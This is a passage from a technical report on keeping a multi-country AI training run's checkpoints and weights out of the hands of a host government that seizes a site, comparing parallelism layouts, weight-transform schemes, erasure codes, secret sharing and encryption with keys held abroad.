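If each of the four sites trains the whole model and divides the state only among its own machines, each machine holds a small shard, but each site holds all 14 TB. NVIDIA used this layout in its two-site test. Each site kept a full copy of the optimizer state, split among its 1,536 GPUs, and this duplication reduced traffic between the sites. The learners in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* are similar, since each is a smaller ordinary data-parallel job.

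Operators could instead divide the optimizer's data among the machines in all the countries. Each site would hold the complete 16-bit weights (2 TB) and a quarter of the master weights and moments (3 TB). This is only 36% of the training state, but it includes a working model. To continue training, the captor could use the 16-bit weights in place of the missing master weights, losing some precision, and rebuild the moments in a few hundred steps.

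Orbax's "replica-parallel" mode suggests a better option for the operators. Normally one replica writes the whole checkpoint while the others do nothing. In this mode, each of $n$ replicas writes $1/n$ of every array. With eight replicas of a 70-billion-parameter model, this cut the average save time from 57 to 24 seconds.

Gaffney and colleagues built this mode for speed, but it could also limit what a seizure captures. If each of the four sites wrote only its quarter to its own disks, a cold seizure would yield 3.5 TB, a quarter of every weight matrix. The other three sites could continue from the state in their machines' memory and write a new checkpoint without needing the missing quarter. Orbax puts all the pieces under one path, so the operators would have to adapt it or use a storage system that spans the sites.

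This arrangement has two weaknesses. A live seizure could still capture everything, since each site has the whole model in memory. Returning to an older checkpoint also requires the disks of all four sites, so if a host state seized one site and the other three then lost power before saving a new checkpoint, the run would be over.

### Splitting the layers between countries

The operators have to split the model itself between sites to keep the full state out of each site's memory as well as off its disks. With pipeline parallelism over four equal sites, each site holds only a 3.5 TB quarter of the state. Anyone who seized that quarter couldn't run it as a model but might save some computing by training the missing layers around it.

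The shares are equal only if the sites are equal. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2026) proposes a scheduler that assigns pipeline stages to regions according to their free GPUs, bandwidth and electricity prices. In one example, it puts four of the six stages of a 70-billion-parameter model in one region and two in another. If those regions were countries, the first would hold about two thirds of the model.

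The storage also has to be split between countries. If the four sites each train a quarter of the layers but save to one shared storage system, the country that hosts that system gets a full copy of the checkpoint.

Without backups, losing any site stops the run. The other three sites hold 10.5 TB between them, but they can't pass data through a model with a quarter of its layers missing and would have to train those layers again. A host state could therefore stop the run by taking a site whose contents it can't use, which gives it leverage even if it doesn't want the model.

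The obvious remedy is for each site to store a copy of the next site's quarter. The run can then survive the loss of any one site, but each site holds 7 TB, or half the state. Sites 1 and 3 together have all of it, so two governments that pooled what they seized could assemble a full checkpoint. In general, with $n$ equal sites and $r$ copies of each shard at different sites, each site holds $r/n$ of the state and the run survives the loss of any $r-1$ sites. (Erasure codes can provide the same protection with a smaller share at each site.)

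The operators could also put the four backups in four additional countries that have no site, because storing a 3.5 TB backup takes one hard disk and no accelerators. Eight governments would then each have access to a quarter of the checkpoint. Fetching a backup would take about 5 minutes at 100 Gbit/s or 47 minutes at 10 Gbit/s.

However, recovery increases each remaining site's share. If the three sites take over the lost site's layers, each trains a third of the model and holds 4.7 TB.

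Operators could also run two pipelines, each spanning two countries. Each site holds half the state, as with backups at neighbouring sites, but the second copy is already in use. If a seizure breaks one pipeline, the other keeps training while the operators decide what to do with the stranded half.

| Layout | On one site's disks | After the loss of one site |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model at each site, each saves everything | 14 TB | The others continue |
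| Whole model at each site, each saves a quarter | 3.5 TB | The others continue from memory |
| Whole model at each site, optimizer data divided among sites | 5 TB, including all 16-bit weights | The others continue after rebuilding the lost part |
| Layers split, no backup | 3.5 TB | The run stops |
| Layers split, backup at one other site | 7 TB | The run resumes from the backup |
| Layers split, backups in four more countries | 3.5 TB | The run resumes from the backup |

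### What slow links allow

*CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of dividing a model between data centres. It rules out tensor parallelism and expert parallelism (which spreads the specialised sub-networks of some models over many machines) because both require communication at every layer. That leaves data and pipeline parallelism.

Chen and colleagues simulated training a 405-billion-parameter model across two data centres. With a 32 Gbit/s link, pipeline parallelism was about three times as fast as synchronous data parallelism. The gap disappeared at around 8 Tbit/s. At 512 Gbit/s, the pipeline took 1.3 times as long as training at a single site. Delays of 4 to 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each stage needed about 109 milliseconds to process one portion of the batch.

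They also simulated four sites by adding artificial delays inside one supercomputer, using a model with layers the size of Llama 3 70B's. With no delay, their best schedule took 0.115 seconds per portion, and small delays didn't change this. When the latency and the transfer time were each twice a stage's computing time, the best schedule took 0.178 seconds, or 55% longer. For a configuration with 16 replicas, those delays correspond to a latency of 76 milliseconds and a bandwidth of about 105 Gbit/s.

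These results depend on schedules designed for slow links, which use larger batches and twice the usual memory for activations (the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next). A conventional schedule took 0.149 seconds without delays and 0.359 seconds under the same delays.

Ordinary internet connections are much too slow. Zhang and colleagues calculate that for a 70-billion-parameter model over a 200 Mbit/s link, each 30 MB transfer would take 1.2 seconds, while the computing for it takes 0.05 seconds, so the GPUs would be idle about 96% of the time.

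The trillion-parameter example needs more bandwidth than these tests. If each batch has 16 million tokens and the model passes 7,168 numbers per token between layers, as DeepSeek-V3 does, each step would send about 230 GB of 16-bit activations across each border and the same amount of gradient data back. With 4.8-second steps, that is about 380 Gbit/s in each direction, far below the 83 Tbit/s for synchronous gradient exchange, which sends its data in a short burst.

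But Decoupled DiLoCo would need less bandwidth. Sending one twenty-fourth of the weights per step in 16-bit format takes about 140 Gbit/s, and the operators could reduce that by synchronising less often. They can't postpone a pipeline's traffic, because the second site has nothing to compute until the first site's activations arrive. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore tolerates the slowest links, but it also gives every site the whole model.

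In a pipeline, an outage at one site or a cut cable also stops the other three sites until the operators restore the connection or move the layers. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other three sites would keep training.

### Making shards from different dates incompatible

A country might collect the whole model over time, even if no country holds all of it at once. Operators move layers between sites when capacity changes, and a host state with an insider at its site could keep copies of layers after they move. A host state could also seize one quarter of the model and obtain the other three later through espionage. Weights change slowly late in training, so pieces from different dates might fit together well enough to be useful.

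In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis (2026) address a similar problem in training by many independent participants, each holding one stage of a pipeline. An attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until it had held every stage. The proposed defence regularly changes the stages' weights in ways that cancel out across the model.

A small example shows how. Let $V$ be the last matrix of one stage and $U$ the first matrix of the next. If nothing else happens between them, only their product affects the model's output:

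$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad U=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad VU=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first stage now chooses a random invertible matrix $T$ and sends it, with its inverse, to the second stage. The first stage replaces $V$ with $VT$, the second replaces $U$ with $T^{-1}U$, and both delete $T$. Suppose $T$ is a 90-degree rotation:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad VT=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{-1}U=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

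Multiplying the two new matrices gives the same product as before, since $VT\,T^{-1}U = VU$. But someone who has the old $V$ and the new $T^{-1}U$ gets the wrong one:

$$V\,(T^{-1}U)=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In a real model, $T$ is much larger (2,048 by 2,048 for one of the models in the tests), and the stages apply a new transform at regular intervals. To join pieces from different dates, an attacker needs the product of all the transforms in between. A participant learns the transforms applied while it is present, so new participants have to wait for two transforms before they get a stage.

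The method adds little overhead. In a 1-billion-parameter model answering queries, having the stages apply a transform every 30 seconds added about 3% to the response time, 0.1% to the traffic and 10% to GPU memory. In training, a transform every 100 steps added 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to memory. With orthogonal transforms (rotations and reflections), three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, reached final losses within 0.01 of those from ordinary training.

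However, the operators in the example would have to change their optimizer. AdamW's second moment averages the squares of the gradients, which discards their signs. A transform mixes the gradients of different weights, so the new second moment can't be calculated without those signs. Long and colleagues use Muon instead, which has no second moment.

To test whether an attacker could repair mismatched pieces, the team built a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from layers with incompatible transforms. Before any retraining, it predicted text about as badly as a model with random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) took at least 60% of the tokens needed to reach that level from scratch. Reaching a perplexity of 17 with orthogonal transforms took at least 80%.

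These figures may overstate how hard the repair would be for a run across four countries. In the experiment, every boundary between layers was inconsistent, while a model split over four sites has only three boundaries between sites. The team found that with few inconsistent boundaries, the best learning rate was closer to the one for fine-tuning a finished model. This suggests an easier repair, although they don't report how many tokens that repair took.

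A captor might also be able to calculate the missing transforms. If the same input passes through the model on two dates, the activations at a boundary differ only by the transforms applied between those dates, provided the weights haven't otherwise changed. With enough activations, a captor could find the combined transform using standard linear algebra. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because inputs rarely repeat. But developers often test successive versions of a model on the same questions, and a site that recorded those activations might be able to approximate the transform well late in training, when the weights change slowly.

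The method also relies on participants deleting the transforms. A volunteer who holds a stage for an hour can record only a few, but a national site that holds the same layers for months could record every transform at the boundaries of its layers and later use them to convert old copies of a neighbour's layers.

### A state that takes many machines at once

The security analysis assumes an attacker with a small share of the machines, which the system assigns to stages at random. Let $p$ be that share, $R$ the number of replicas of each stage, $S$ the number of stages and $T$ the number of transform intervals (here a count, not a matrix). In a standard language model, each stage depends on the transforms at both of its boundaries, so the attacker has to obtain every stage within three consecutive intervals. The chance of succeeding at least once is approximately

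$$(T-2)\,(3pR)^S$$

as long as $3pR$ is small. More replicas raise this chance, because each stage then exists in more places where the attacker might land. With ten stages, doubling the number of replicas multiplies the chance by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000.

A 100-day run with 4.8-second steps and a transform every 100 steps has 18,000 intervals. For an attacker with 0.1% of the machines and ten stages, the exact version of the formula gives a probability of about one in 100 billion with 10 replicas, 2.4% with 100 replicas and over 99% with 200. This assumes the attacker's share stays constant as the run grows. An attacker with a fixed number of machines would have a smaller share of a larger run, which roughly cancels the effect of adding replicas.

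A host state doesn't fit these assumptions. If it seizes one of four equal sites, it gets a quarter of the machines in the same interval and has no need to rejoin or wait. With random assignment, the chance that its machines include every stage is

$$\left(1-(1-p)^R\right)^S$$

With $p = 1/4$ and ten stages, the chance of getting a complete set is about 2% for 4 replicas and 97% for 20. In the earlier example, where one site had room for about 260 replicas, the state would almost certainly get one. All the pieces would come from the same interval, so the transforms would cancel and the model would work.

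The operators of a multi-country run should therefore assign stages to countries permanently, not at random as Long and colleagues recommend for volunteers. A seized site then contains only its own quarter of the layers, however many replicas it has. The transforms don't protect that quarter, but they make it harder to combine with layers from another date.

Operators can't restore a run from mismatched checkpoint shards either, so they need a complete set from the same save. Anyone who captures such a set can also restore the model. If each site also backs up its neighbour's quarter, sites 1 and 3 still hold a complete set between them. Their governments don't have to seize the shards on the same day, as long as both sites still have the backups from the same save. Deleting old backups promptly would reduce the risk, but the operators need to keep some in case they have to restore the run.

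## Erasure codes and secret sharing

Backing up each quarter of the checkpoint at a neighbouring site protects the run against losing a site, but it doubles what a host state captures by seizing one. An erasure code gives the same protection with less data at each site. An $(n, k)$ code turns a file into $n$ fragments, each $1/k$ the size of the file, and any $k$ of them can rebuild it.

An erasure code guarantees that $k$ fragments are enough to rebuild the data, but fewer than $k$ may still be useful to whoever takes them. Secret sharing guarantees that fewer than $k$ are useless, though in its strictest form it needs as much disk space as full copies.

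### Rebuilding a file from some of its fragments

The smallest useful code has three sites, and Dropbox uses it for files that people rarely open. Le (2019), in *How we optimized Magic Pocket for cold storage*, explains the layout. The system cuts a block of data into halves $A$ and $B$ and stores them in two regions. A third region gets the XOR of the two, which has a 1 wherever the bits of $A$ and $B$ differ and a 0 wherever they match:

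$$A = 1011,\qquad B = 0110,\qquad A \oplus B = 1101$$

If the region storing $A$ is destroyed, the XOR of the other two fragments recovers $A$, since $0110 \oplus 1101 = 1011$. The three regions store 1.5 times the size of the file in total. Two full copies would take twice the file's size and also survive only one loss.

Erasure codes work on weights even though weights are fractions. *GhostServe* (Jayakody, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies erasure codes to the working data of models that are answering queries. It treats the 16 bits of each number as an integer, which is exactly reversible. Applied to weights, the same method rebuilds a checkpoint that is identical to the original, bit for bit.

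A single XOR can replace only one missing fragment. Surviving two losses takes two different mixtures of the data. *ECCHECK*, by Qi, Li and colleagues, gives an example in which four machines hold $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. If $a = 5$ and $b = 3$, the last two machines hold 8 and 2. Adding these gives $2a = 10$ and subtracting them gives $2b = 6$, so those two machines are enough to recover both originals. Every other pair works too. In general, each fragment is one equation in $k$ unknowns, and the designer chooses the equations so that any $k$ of them have exactly one solution. Reed–Solomon codes, the standard choice, do this in a finite number system where results never grow or need rounding.

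With $n = 4$ and $k = 3$, the 14 TB checkpoint becomes three pieces of about 4.7 TB and a fourth fragment that is the XOR of all three. The four sites store 18.7 TB in total, compared with 56 TB for four full copies, and the checkpoint survives the loss of any one site. With $k = 2$, each site stores 7 TB and the checkpoint survives the loss of any two. Storing each quarter of the checkpoint at two neighbouring sites also takes 7 TB per site, but that scheme fails if both sites holding the same quarter are lost.

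### Codes inside a training cluster

Training systems already use erasure codes, but to recover from machine failures rather than to protect against seizure. An early example is *ECRM* (2021), designed for recommendation models, whose large tables fill the memory of tens or hundreds of servers. Qi and colleagues point out that ECRM can handle only one failed server at a time.

*Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale with Reliable and Efficient In-memory Checkpointing* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes REFT, a checkpointing system for language models. Suppose four machines hold replicas of the same part of a model. Each machine saves a different quarter of that part to its host memory, along with an XOR of pieces from the other three quarters. If one machine fails, the survivors combine their XORs with their own pieces to recover its quarter. The XOR is the size of a twelfth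 of the part, so each machine stores one third of the part's size in total, as in a (4, 3) code.

REFT needs no network traffic to create this redundancy. Each machine trains a replica, so it already has the other machines' quarters in memory and can compute the XOR by itself. In a test with a small model on 128 GPUs, REFT took 0.75 seconds to load from memory, compared with 9.27 seconds for loading from shared storage.

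ECCHECK lets operators choose how many simultaneous failures to survive. It uses some machines as data nodes and the rest as parity nodes, and keeps all the fragments in host memory. With four machines and double storage, plain replication in pairs survives four of the six possible two-machine failures, while the erasure code survives all six. The difference grows with the size of the cluster. For 2,000 machines in groups of four, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, the formulas from Qi and colleagues give a 90% chance of recovering everything with replication and 99.8% with the code.

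*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), the newest of these systems, stores its redundant data closest to the original. It handles failures that crash a training process or damage some of a GPU's memory but leave the GPU usable. For every 1,024 pages of training state in GPU memory, Leto stores 16 parity pages in the host memory of the same server, plus one more to protect the parity pages. This adds 1.7% to the size of the state and 0.6% to the time of a training step. In tests with a failure every ten minutes, Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds.

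Erasure coding limits what a host state captures only if the fragments are in different countries. If the data and the parity are in one building, the host state takes the machines that hold both. A cold seizure erases both, because they are in memory. In a live seizure, the captor may even be able to use the parity to repair parts of the training state that were damaged in the process.

### What coding across data centres costs

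Large internet companies have spread coded files over distant data centres for more than a decade. *f4* (Muralidhar, Lloyd and colleagues, 2014) reports that Facebook cut the disk space used for each byte of older photos and videos from 3.6 bytes to 2.8 and then 2.1, using one code within each data centre and XOR between data centres. *Giza* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2017) reports that Microsoft ran a coded system in 11 data centres on three continents.

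Two storage systems that use the same erasure code can expose very different data to a host state. In Le's account of the Facebook design, two regions each store a different whole block, and a third stores the XOR of the two. Dropbox uses the same code but cuts every block in half. If a training run copied Facebook's layout, one country might hold all of Monday's checkpoint, another all of Tuesday's, and a third the XOR. Each of the first two would have a complete, readable training state. To prevent this, the operators of a multi-country run have to split each checkpoint, as Dropbox does with its blocks.

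Apple's storage system is the most detailed public case. *ACOS*, by Baron, Bousquet and colleagues, describes how the system cuts each object into four segments, adds an XOR of all four, and places the five pieces in data centres on both sides of North America. The previous version kept two full copies. The change reduced total storage from 2.40 to 1.50 bytes per byte of data. Both figures include the overhead of a separate code that protects against disk failures inside each data centre.

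Reads became about 50 milliseconds slower, which is the average delay between two regions. The XOR usually takes less than a third of a millisecond. Apple's software normally fetches the four nearest segments, even when one is the XOR and the software has to reconstruct a segment that is available farther away. Dropbox also measured a delay of about one network round trip, but its slowest reads became faster because the system requests fragments from all three regions and uses the first two to arrive.

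Delays of this size don't matter for a checkpoint, but the amount of data does. To restore an old checkpoint, a site in the four-country run has to fetch two fragments, 9.3 TB in total, to add to the one it already has. This takes 12 minutes at 100 Gbit/s or 2.1 hours at 10 Gbit/s, which is a third less time than fetching a full copy from abroad but much more than reading one from local disks.

Replacing a lost fragment is less efficient. A new site needs 4.7 TB, but three fragments have to reach one place to produce it, so up to 14 TB crosses borders. If a disk failure destroyed 1 TB of a fragment, the repair would require 3 TB from other countries. Apple's local code avoids this by repairing disks with data from the same building. The four sites should do the same, or simply keep a duplicate of their own fragment. (Often there is a shortcut. If the sites train in data parallel and the checkpoint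 is recent enough to be in memory somewhere, a site that has it can compute the missing fragment and send only that.)

Once a site is gone for good, the remaining three hold exactly the three fragments needed to rebuild the checkpoint, so losing one more would make it unrecoverable. They would probably switch to a (3, 2) code for the next checkpoint, which would raise each country's share from 4.7 to 7 TB.

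Apple's system can't serve data if two regions fail together. Baron and colleagues calculate that this should make data unreachable for about 0.03 seconds a year, assuming that each region is available 99.999% of the time and that regions fail independently. Failures wouldn't be independent in a training run across several countries, because a war can hit neighbouring countries at once, as in March 2026, and allied governments might act together.

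Dropbox engineers first spent more than nine months on a single system that coded data across all regions, then abandoned it because one software bug could have destroyed every fragment. The version they built instead keeps the regions separate, so each can run different software and delete its fragments on its own schedule. A multi-country run has an extra reason to keep its regions separate. If one control system can delete fragments everywhere, a host state that captures an administrator's session might be able to destroy the other countries' fragments too.

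### What a single fragment gives away

Most storage systems use systematic codes, which split the original data into $k$ ordinary shards and add parity fragments. In the (4, 3) example, three of the sites each hold 4.7 TB of original data that anyone can read, and the fourth holds a mixture of the three shards.

A readable third of the checkpoint can contain the whole model. If the operators wrote the checkpoint as one file that began with the 2 TB of 16-bit weights, and cut it into consecutive segments as Apple does, the first site would get a complete working model. Even the 4 TB of 32-bit master weights would fit into one segment. The operators should therefore code each weight matrix separately, so that each data site gets a third of every matrix. They should also leave out the redundant 16-bit copy, because otherwise a site might hold one third of the weights in 16-bit form and a different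 third in 32-bit form.

Non-systematic codes mix all the data into every fragment, so no site can read a parameter directly. Qi and colleagues mention that such codes can improve security, but they treat security as out of scope, and ECCHECK uses a systematic code because it takes less computation.

A mixed fragment still carries information about the original data, and nothing in the design of an erasure code prevents a captor from using it. Suppose a fragment contains the sum of two whole numbers between 0 and 9. If the sum is 17, the numbers must be 8 and 9, in either order. If it is 9, there are ten possibilities. Neural network weights are also far from random, since most are small and many change little from day to day. A captor who holds the XOR of three parts of a checkpoint, and older copies of two of them from an insider, could probably work out the signs and approximate sizes of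 many weights in the third.

### Secret sharing

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that does prevent them. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. For $k = 2$, the secret is the height at which a line with a random slope crosses the vertical axis. Each participant gets a different point elsewhere on the line.

Take the secret 7 and the random slope 3, and do the arithmetic modulo 11 (keeping only the remainder after division by 11). The line is $f(x) = 7 + 3x$, and the four shares are

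$$f(1) = 10,\qquad f(2) = 2,\qquad f(3) = 5,\qquad f(4) = 8$$

Someone with the first two shares finds the slope, $2 - 10 = -8 \equiv 3$, and then the secret, $10 - 3 = 7$. Someone with only the first share knows that the secret plus the slope is 10. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits this with exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the share alone gives no information about the secret, however much computing power its holder has. Cryptographers call this unconditional security.

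With $k = 3$, Shamir's secret sharing uses a parabola, $f(x) = s + r_1 x + r_2 x^2$, where $s$ is the secret and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random. A Reed–Solomon code can use the same kind of curve with data for all three coefficients, so its fragments are a third the size, but each one reveals some information about the data.

Each share in Shamir's scheme is as large as the secret. For the example checkpoint, each site would store 14 TB and the four together would store 56 TB, the same as with full copies. The operators would also need 28 TB of random numbers for each checkpoint, or about 16 GB per second at one checkpoint every 30 minutes. They might generate these numbers from a short seed with a cipher, but the security would then depend on the cipher and no longer be unconditional.

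Ramp schemes, which G. R. Blakley and Catherine Meadows studied in 1984, need less storage but protect against fewer captured shares. With $k = 3$, the operators can put data in two of the three positions and a random number in the third. Each site then stores 7 TB, half as much as with Shamir's method. One captured share reveals nothing, however much computing power the captor has, but two reveal partial information. The scheme therefore suits operators whose main worry is a single host state acting alone.

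By contrast, Michael Rabin's information dispersal algorithm (1989) puts data in every position, so each fragment is only $14/k$ TB. It is essentially a non-systematic erasure code, so it guarantees recovery but not secrecy.

Hugo Krawczyk combined the two methods in *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993):

1. Choose a random key and encrypt the checkpoint with it.
2. Split the ciphertext into $n$ fragments with Rabin's method, so that any $k$ rebuild it.
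3. Split the key with Shamir's method, using the same $n$ and $k$.
4. Give each site one fragment and one key share, then delete the key.

For $k = 3$, each site stores 4.7 TB and a key share of perhaps 32 bytes. A host state that captures two sites has two thirds of the ciphertext but learns nothing about the key from the shares. The key's secrecy is unconditional, but the checkpoint's secrecy depends on the cipher. If someone broke the cipher, the captured fragments would be about as useful as those of an ordinary erasure code. This risk is probably acceptable, since a model loses most of its value long before anyone is likely to break a modern cipher.

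AONT-RS, which Jason Resch and James Plank published in 2011, needs no separate key shares. It encrypts the data with a random key and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole ciphertext. It then XORs the key with the hash, appends the result to the ciphertext and splits everything with a systematic Reed–Solomon code. Anyone with $k$ fragments can rebuild the ciphertext, recompute the hash and recover the key. Anyone with fewer can't compute the hash, because part of the ciphertext is missing. The secrecy depends on both the cipher and the hash function.

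| Method, with $n = 4$ and $k = 3$ | Per site | All four sites | What one captured site reveals | What secrecy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic erasure code | 4.7 TB | 18.7 TB | A readable third, or the parity | No secrecy |
| Rabin | 4.7 TB | 18.7 TB | Mixed data that leaks some information | No guarantee |
| Ramp scheme | 7 TB | 28 TB | Nothing | True randomness |
| Shamir | 14 TB | 56 TB | Nothing | True randomness |
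| Krawczyk | 4.7 TB and a key share | 18.7 TB | Nothing usable | A cipher |
| AONT-RS | 4.7 TB | 18.7 TB | Nothing usable | A cipher and a hash function |

Krawczyk's method and AONT-RS look like the best fit for checkpoints, because they add almost nothing to the cost of an erasure code. Both use a new key for each checkpoint, so a captor can't combine a fragment from May with fragments from July. (Operators can also encrypt the checkpoint whole and divide only the key among countries.)

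### How many losses and how many captures

Secret sharing has a threshold: $k$ shares rebuild the checkpoint, and $k - 1$ reveal nothing usable. (The ramp scheme is an exception, because its protection stops earlier.) Suppose each of $n$ countries holds one share. If $f$ countries drop out, the other $n - f$ must still have at least $k$ shares. If an adversary captures the shares of $c$ countries, $c$ must be less than $k$. Together, these conditions are

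$$c + 1 \le k \le n - f$$

Some $k$ satisfies both only if $c + f \le n - 1$, so every additional capture that the operators want to resist costs them one loss that they could have survived. For four countries:

| $k$ | Per site with Krawczyk's method | Losses survived | Captures resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 TB | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 TB | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.7 TB | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.5 TB | 0 | 3 |

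The row for $k = 1$ is equivalent to full copies at every site, since one share is enough to rebuild everything.

With $k = 4$, both a captor and the operators need all four shares. Any country can therefore block recovery without soldiers, by withholding its share or wiping its disks. It could also send back an altered share, so the other countries need to keep a hash of every share to detect a bad one and treat it as missing.

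A seizure is both a loss and a capture, because the operators no longer have the share and the host state does. To withstand $s$ seizures, they need $s + 1 \le k \le n - s$, which is possible only if

$$n \ge 2s + 1$$

Withstanding one seizure therefore requires at least three countries, and withstanding two requires at least five. The example run has four, so it can withstand one seizure with either $k = 2$ or $k = 3$. With $k = 2$, the operators can still recover the checkpoint if a second site loses power during the crisis, but two host states could also rebuild it by pooling their shares. Setting $k = 3$ prevents that, but the operators then need all three remaining sites to recover.

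If two of the four host states act together against the other two, no threshold $k$ lets the other two rebuild the checkpoint while denying it to the allies, because the shares are interchangeable. With $k = 2$, both pairs can rebuild it. With $k = 3$, neither pair can, so the allies capture nothing useful, but the other two can't restore the run from storage.

The cheapest solution is to add a fifth country that stores a share but does no training. With $n = 5$ and $k = 3$, each country holds 4.7 TB, for a total of 23.3 TB, and the checkpoint withstands two seizures. The fifth country needs a hard disk and a good network connection. It also gains considerable power, because if the other four split into two pairs in a dispute, whichever pair gets its share can rebuild the checkpoint.

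The counts above assume that each country holds one share. If one country holds two of four shares and its government seizes them, the operators lose two shares and the host state gains two. With $k = 2$, the host state can rebuild the whole checkpoint. With $k = 3$, the operators can't restore it from the two shares left in other countries. In general, if the $s$ countries with the most shares hold $w$ shares in total, the operators need $n \ge 2w + 1$, where $n$ now counts shares. Sites in different countries may also have to count as one if a single government can give orders to the company that runs them.

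A captor learns no more from three copies of the same share than from one. Extra copies that a site keeps to protect against disk failures should therefore always be copies of the share that the country already has.

### The machines that encode and rebuild

These guarantees cover only stored data. In Apple's system, the region that receives an object holds the whole object before splitting it, and a region that repairs a missing segment first collects the other four. A training site that encodes or rebuilds a checkpoint in the ordinary way also holds the complete training state in memory during the process. If the software assembles the checkpoint on a local disk before loading it, a full copy may remain there and be recoverable in a cold seizure.

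Krawczyk's method limits this exposure during repairs. The machine that rebuilds a lost fragment needs only other fragments of ciphertext, so it can be in any country as long as the key shares stay where they are. Replacing a lost key share is a separate, small job.

In a data-parallel run, every site already has the whole model in memory, so each can compute its own fragment, as in REFT, and nothing has to cross a border when the run saves. This requires the replicas to be identical to the last bit, so sites that synchronise only occasionally would have to encode the last version they all shared. If the sites use encryption, they also need to agree on a key for each checkpoint and delete every copy of that key afterwards.

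A host state can also defeat the scheme through the network. Each site must be able to request fragments from the others to recover from ordinary failures. A host state that takes over a running site could use the site's credentials to request the missing 9.3 TB, along with any key shares. The other countries would have about 12 minutes to cut it off at 100 Gbit/s, but only about a second over the 83 Tbit/s links that synchronous training needs. Requiring someone in each of the other countries to approve a restore would be safer but would slow recovery.

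If the sites split the layers between them, no site needs to see the whole state, and coding can preserve this. Suppose a fifth country stores the XOR of the four 3.5 TB quarters. It does the work of the four backup countries in the earlier layout, because any one missing quarter can be recovered from the XOR and the other three. The sites can compute the XOR without showing each other their layers:

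1. The fifth country generates a random string as long as one quarter and sends it to site 1.
2. Site 1 XORs its quarter into the string and sends the result to site 2. Sites 2, 3 and 4 do the same in turn.
3. Site 4 sends the result to the fifth country, which XORs it with the original random string. This cancels the randomness and leaves the XOR of the four quarters.

Each training site receives only data that looks random. To recover a lost quarter, the fifth country XORs its stored fragment with a new random string and sends the result through the three remaining sites. The replacement site receives the final result and the random string and XORs them to get the quarter. The sites can pass the data along as it arrives, so this should take little longer than fetching an ordinary backup.

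This relay is a sketch built from standard cryptographic techniques, and it would need testing at this scale. It also assumes that the participants don't collude. For example, the fifth country and site 2 could together extract site 1's quarter, because the fifth country knows the random string and site 2 knows what site 1 turned it into.

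## Encrypted checkpoints with keys held abroad

Encryption lets every site store the full 14 TB checkpoint on its own disks and keep only a 32-byte key abroad. After a power cut, the site fetches only the key, which takes a fraction of a second. A host state that seizes the site while its machines are powered off gets the whole checkpoint but can't read it.

However, a site can't train on ciphertext. It has to decrypt a checkpoint to restore it, which puts the full training state back on the host's territory in readable form. The protection therefore depends on who can release the keys and how carefully they check before doing so.

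### How envelope encryption works

Envelope encryption uses two keys so that the checkpoint never has to leave the site. A data key encrypts the checkpoint, and a second key encrypts only the data key. The second key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without ever revealing it, and this device can be in another country. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the procedure:

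1. The machine that has the data generates a random data key.
2. It encrypts the data with this key, usually with the AES-256 cipher.
3. It asks the key service to encrypt, or "wrap", the data key with the second key.
4. It stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted data.

To read the data, the machine sends the wrapped key to the service, gets the data key back and decrypts the data locally. Google recommends a new data key for every write. Its key service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, which is plenty for a key.

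In the example, each of the 96 servers that hold one replica would encrypt its 146 GB with its own data key. The usual mode of AES can encrypt at most 64 GiB in one operation, so each server would have to split its data into at least three pieces. A modern processor core can encrypt a few gigabytes per second, so a server with dozens of cores would probably need only seconds, and it could do this while training continues.

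Existing checkpointing software can accommodate this step. PyTorch lets developers add an extension that transforms each file as the software writes it. PyTorch's engineers used it for compression, and a comment in the source code, in a copy hosted by Gemfury, lists encryption as another use.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that applies envelope encryption to finished models. It encrypts each weight matrix with a separate data key and wraps all the data keys with a master key. The file also contains a signed policy, which a remote key service checks before it releases any keys. The assumed attacker has the complete file but no keys, which matches a cold seizure. The paper leaves protection of the key service out of scope.

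The names and shapes of the matrices stay readable in this format, so that software can load parts of a file without decrypting the rest. A host state that seized the file would learn the model's architecture. The operators of a multi-country run could also encrypt this information, as well as the configuration files and logs that are often stored on the same disk as the checkpoints.

### Sites that can read their own checkpoints

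Cloud companies already sell envelope encryption with the second key held elsewhere. With Google Cloud's External Key Manager, the customer's key stays in a system outside Google, and Google's software contacts that system for each operation. The service works with Cloud Storage and with Managed Lustre, a fast file system. Each request can include a reason, and the customer can configure the outside system to refuse requests made for certain reasons. Customers can revoke access at any time and have a "sovereign partner" run the key system for them.

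AWS's *External key stores* describes a similar product. Both companies encrypt the data key twice, once with their own key and once with the customer's, so neither the company nor the customer can decrypt it alone.

In the usual setup, a site can fetch any data key at any time. This is convenient, and it protects against a cold seizure as long as the site's credentials aren't stored on the seized disks. In a live seizure, the host state can use the credentials itself. If the site keeps about 40 old checkpoints with 96 wrapped data keys each, it has 3,840 keys. At 35 milliseconds per request, the host state could unwrap the newest checkpoint's keys in about 3 seconds and all of them in just over two minutes. With coded fragments, it would also have to download the missing data, which gives the other countries more time to cut off its access.

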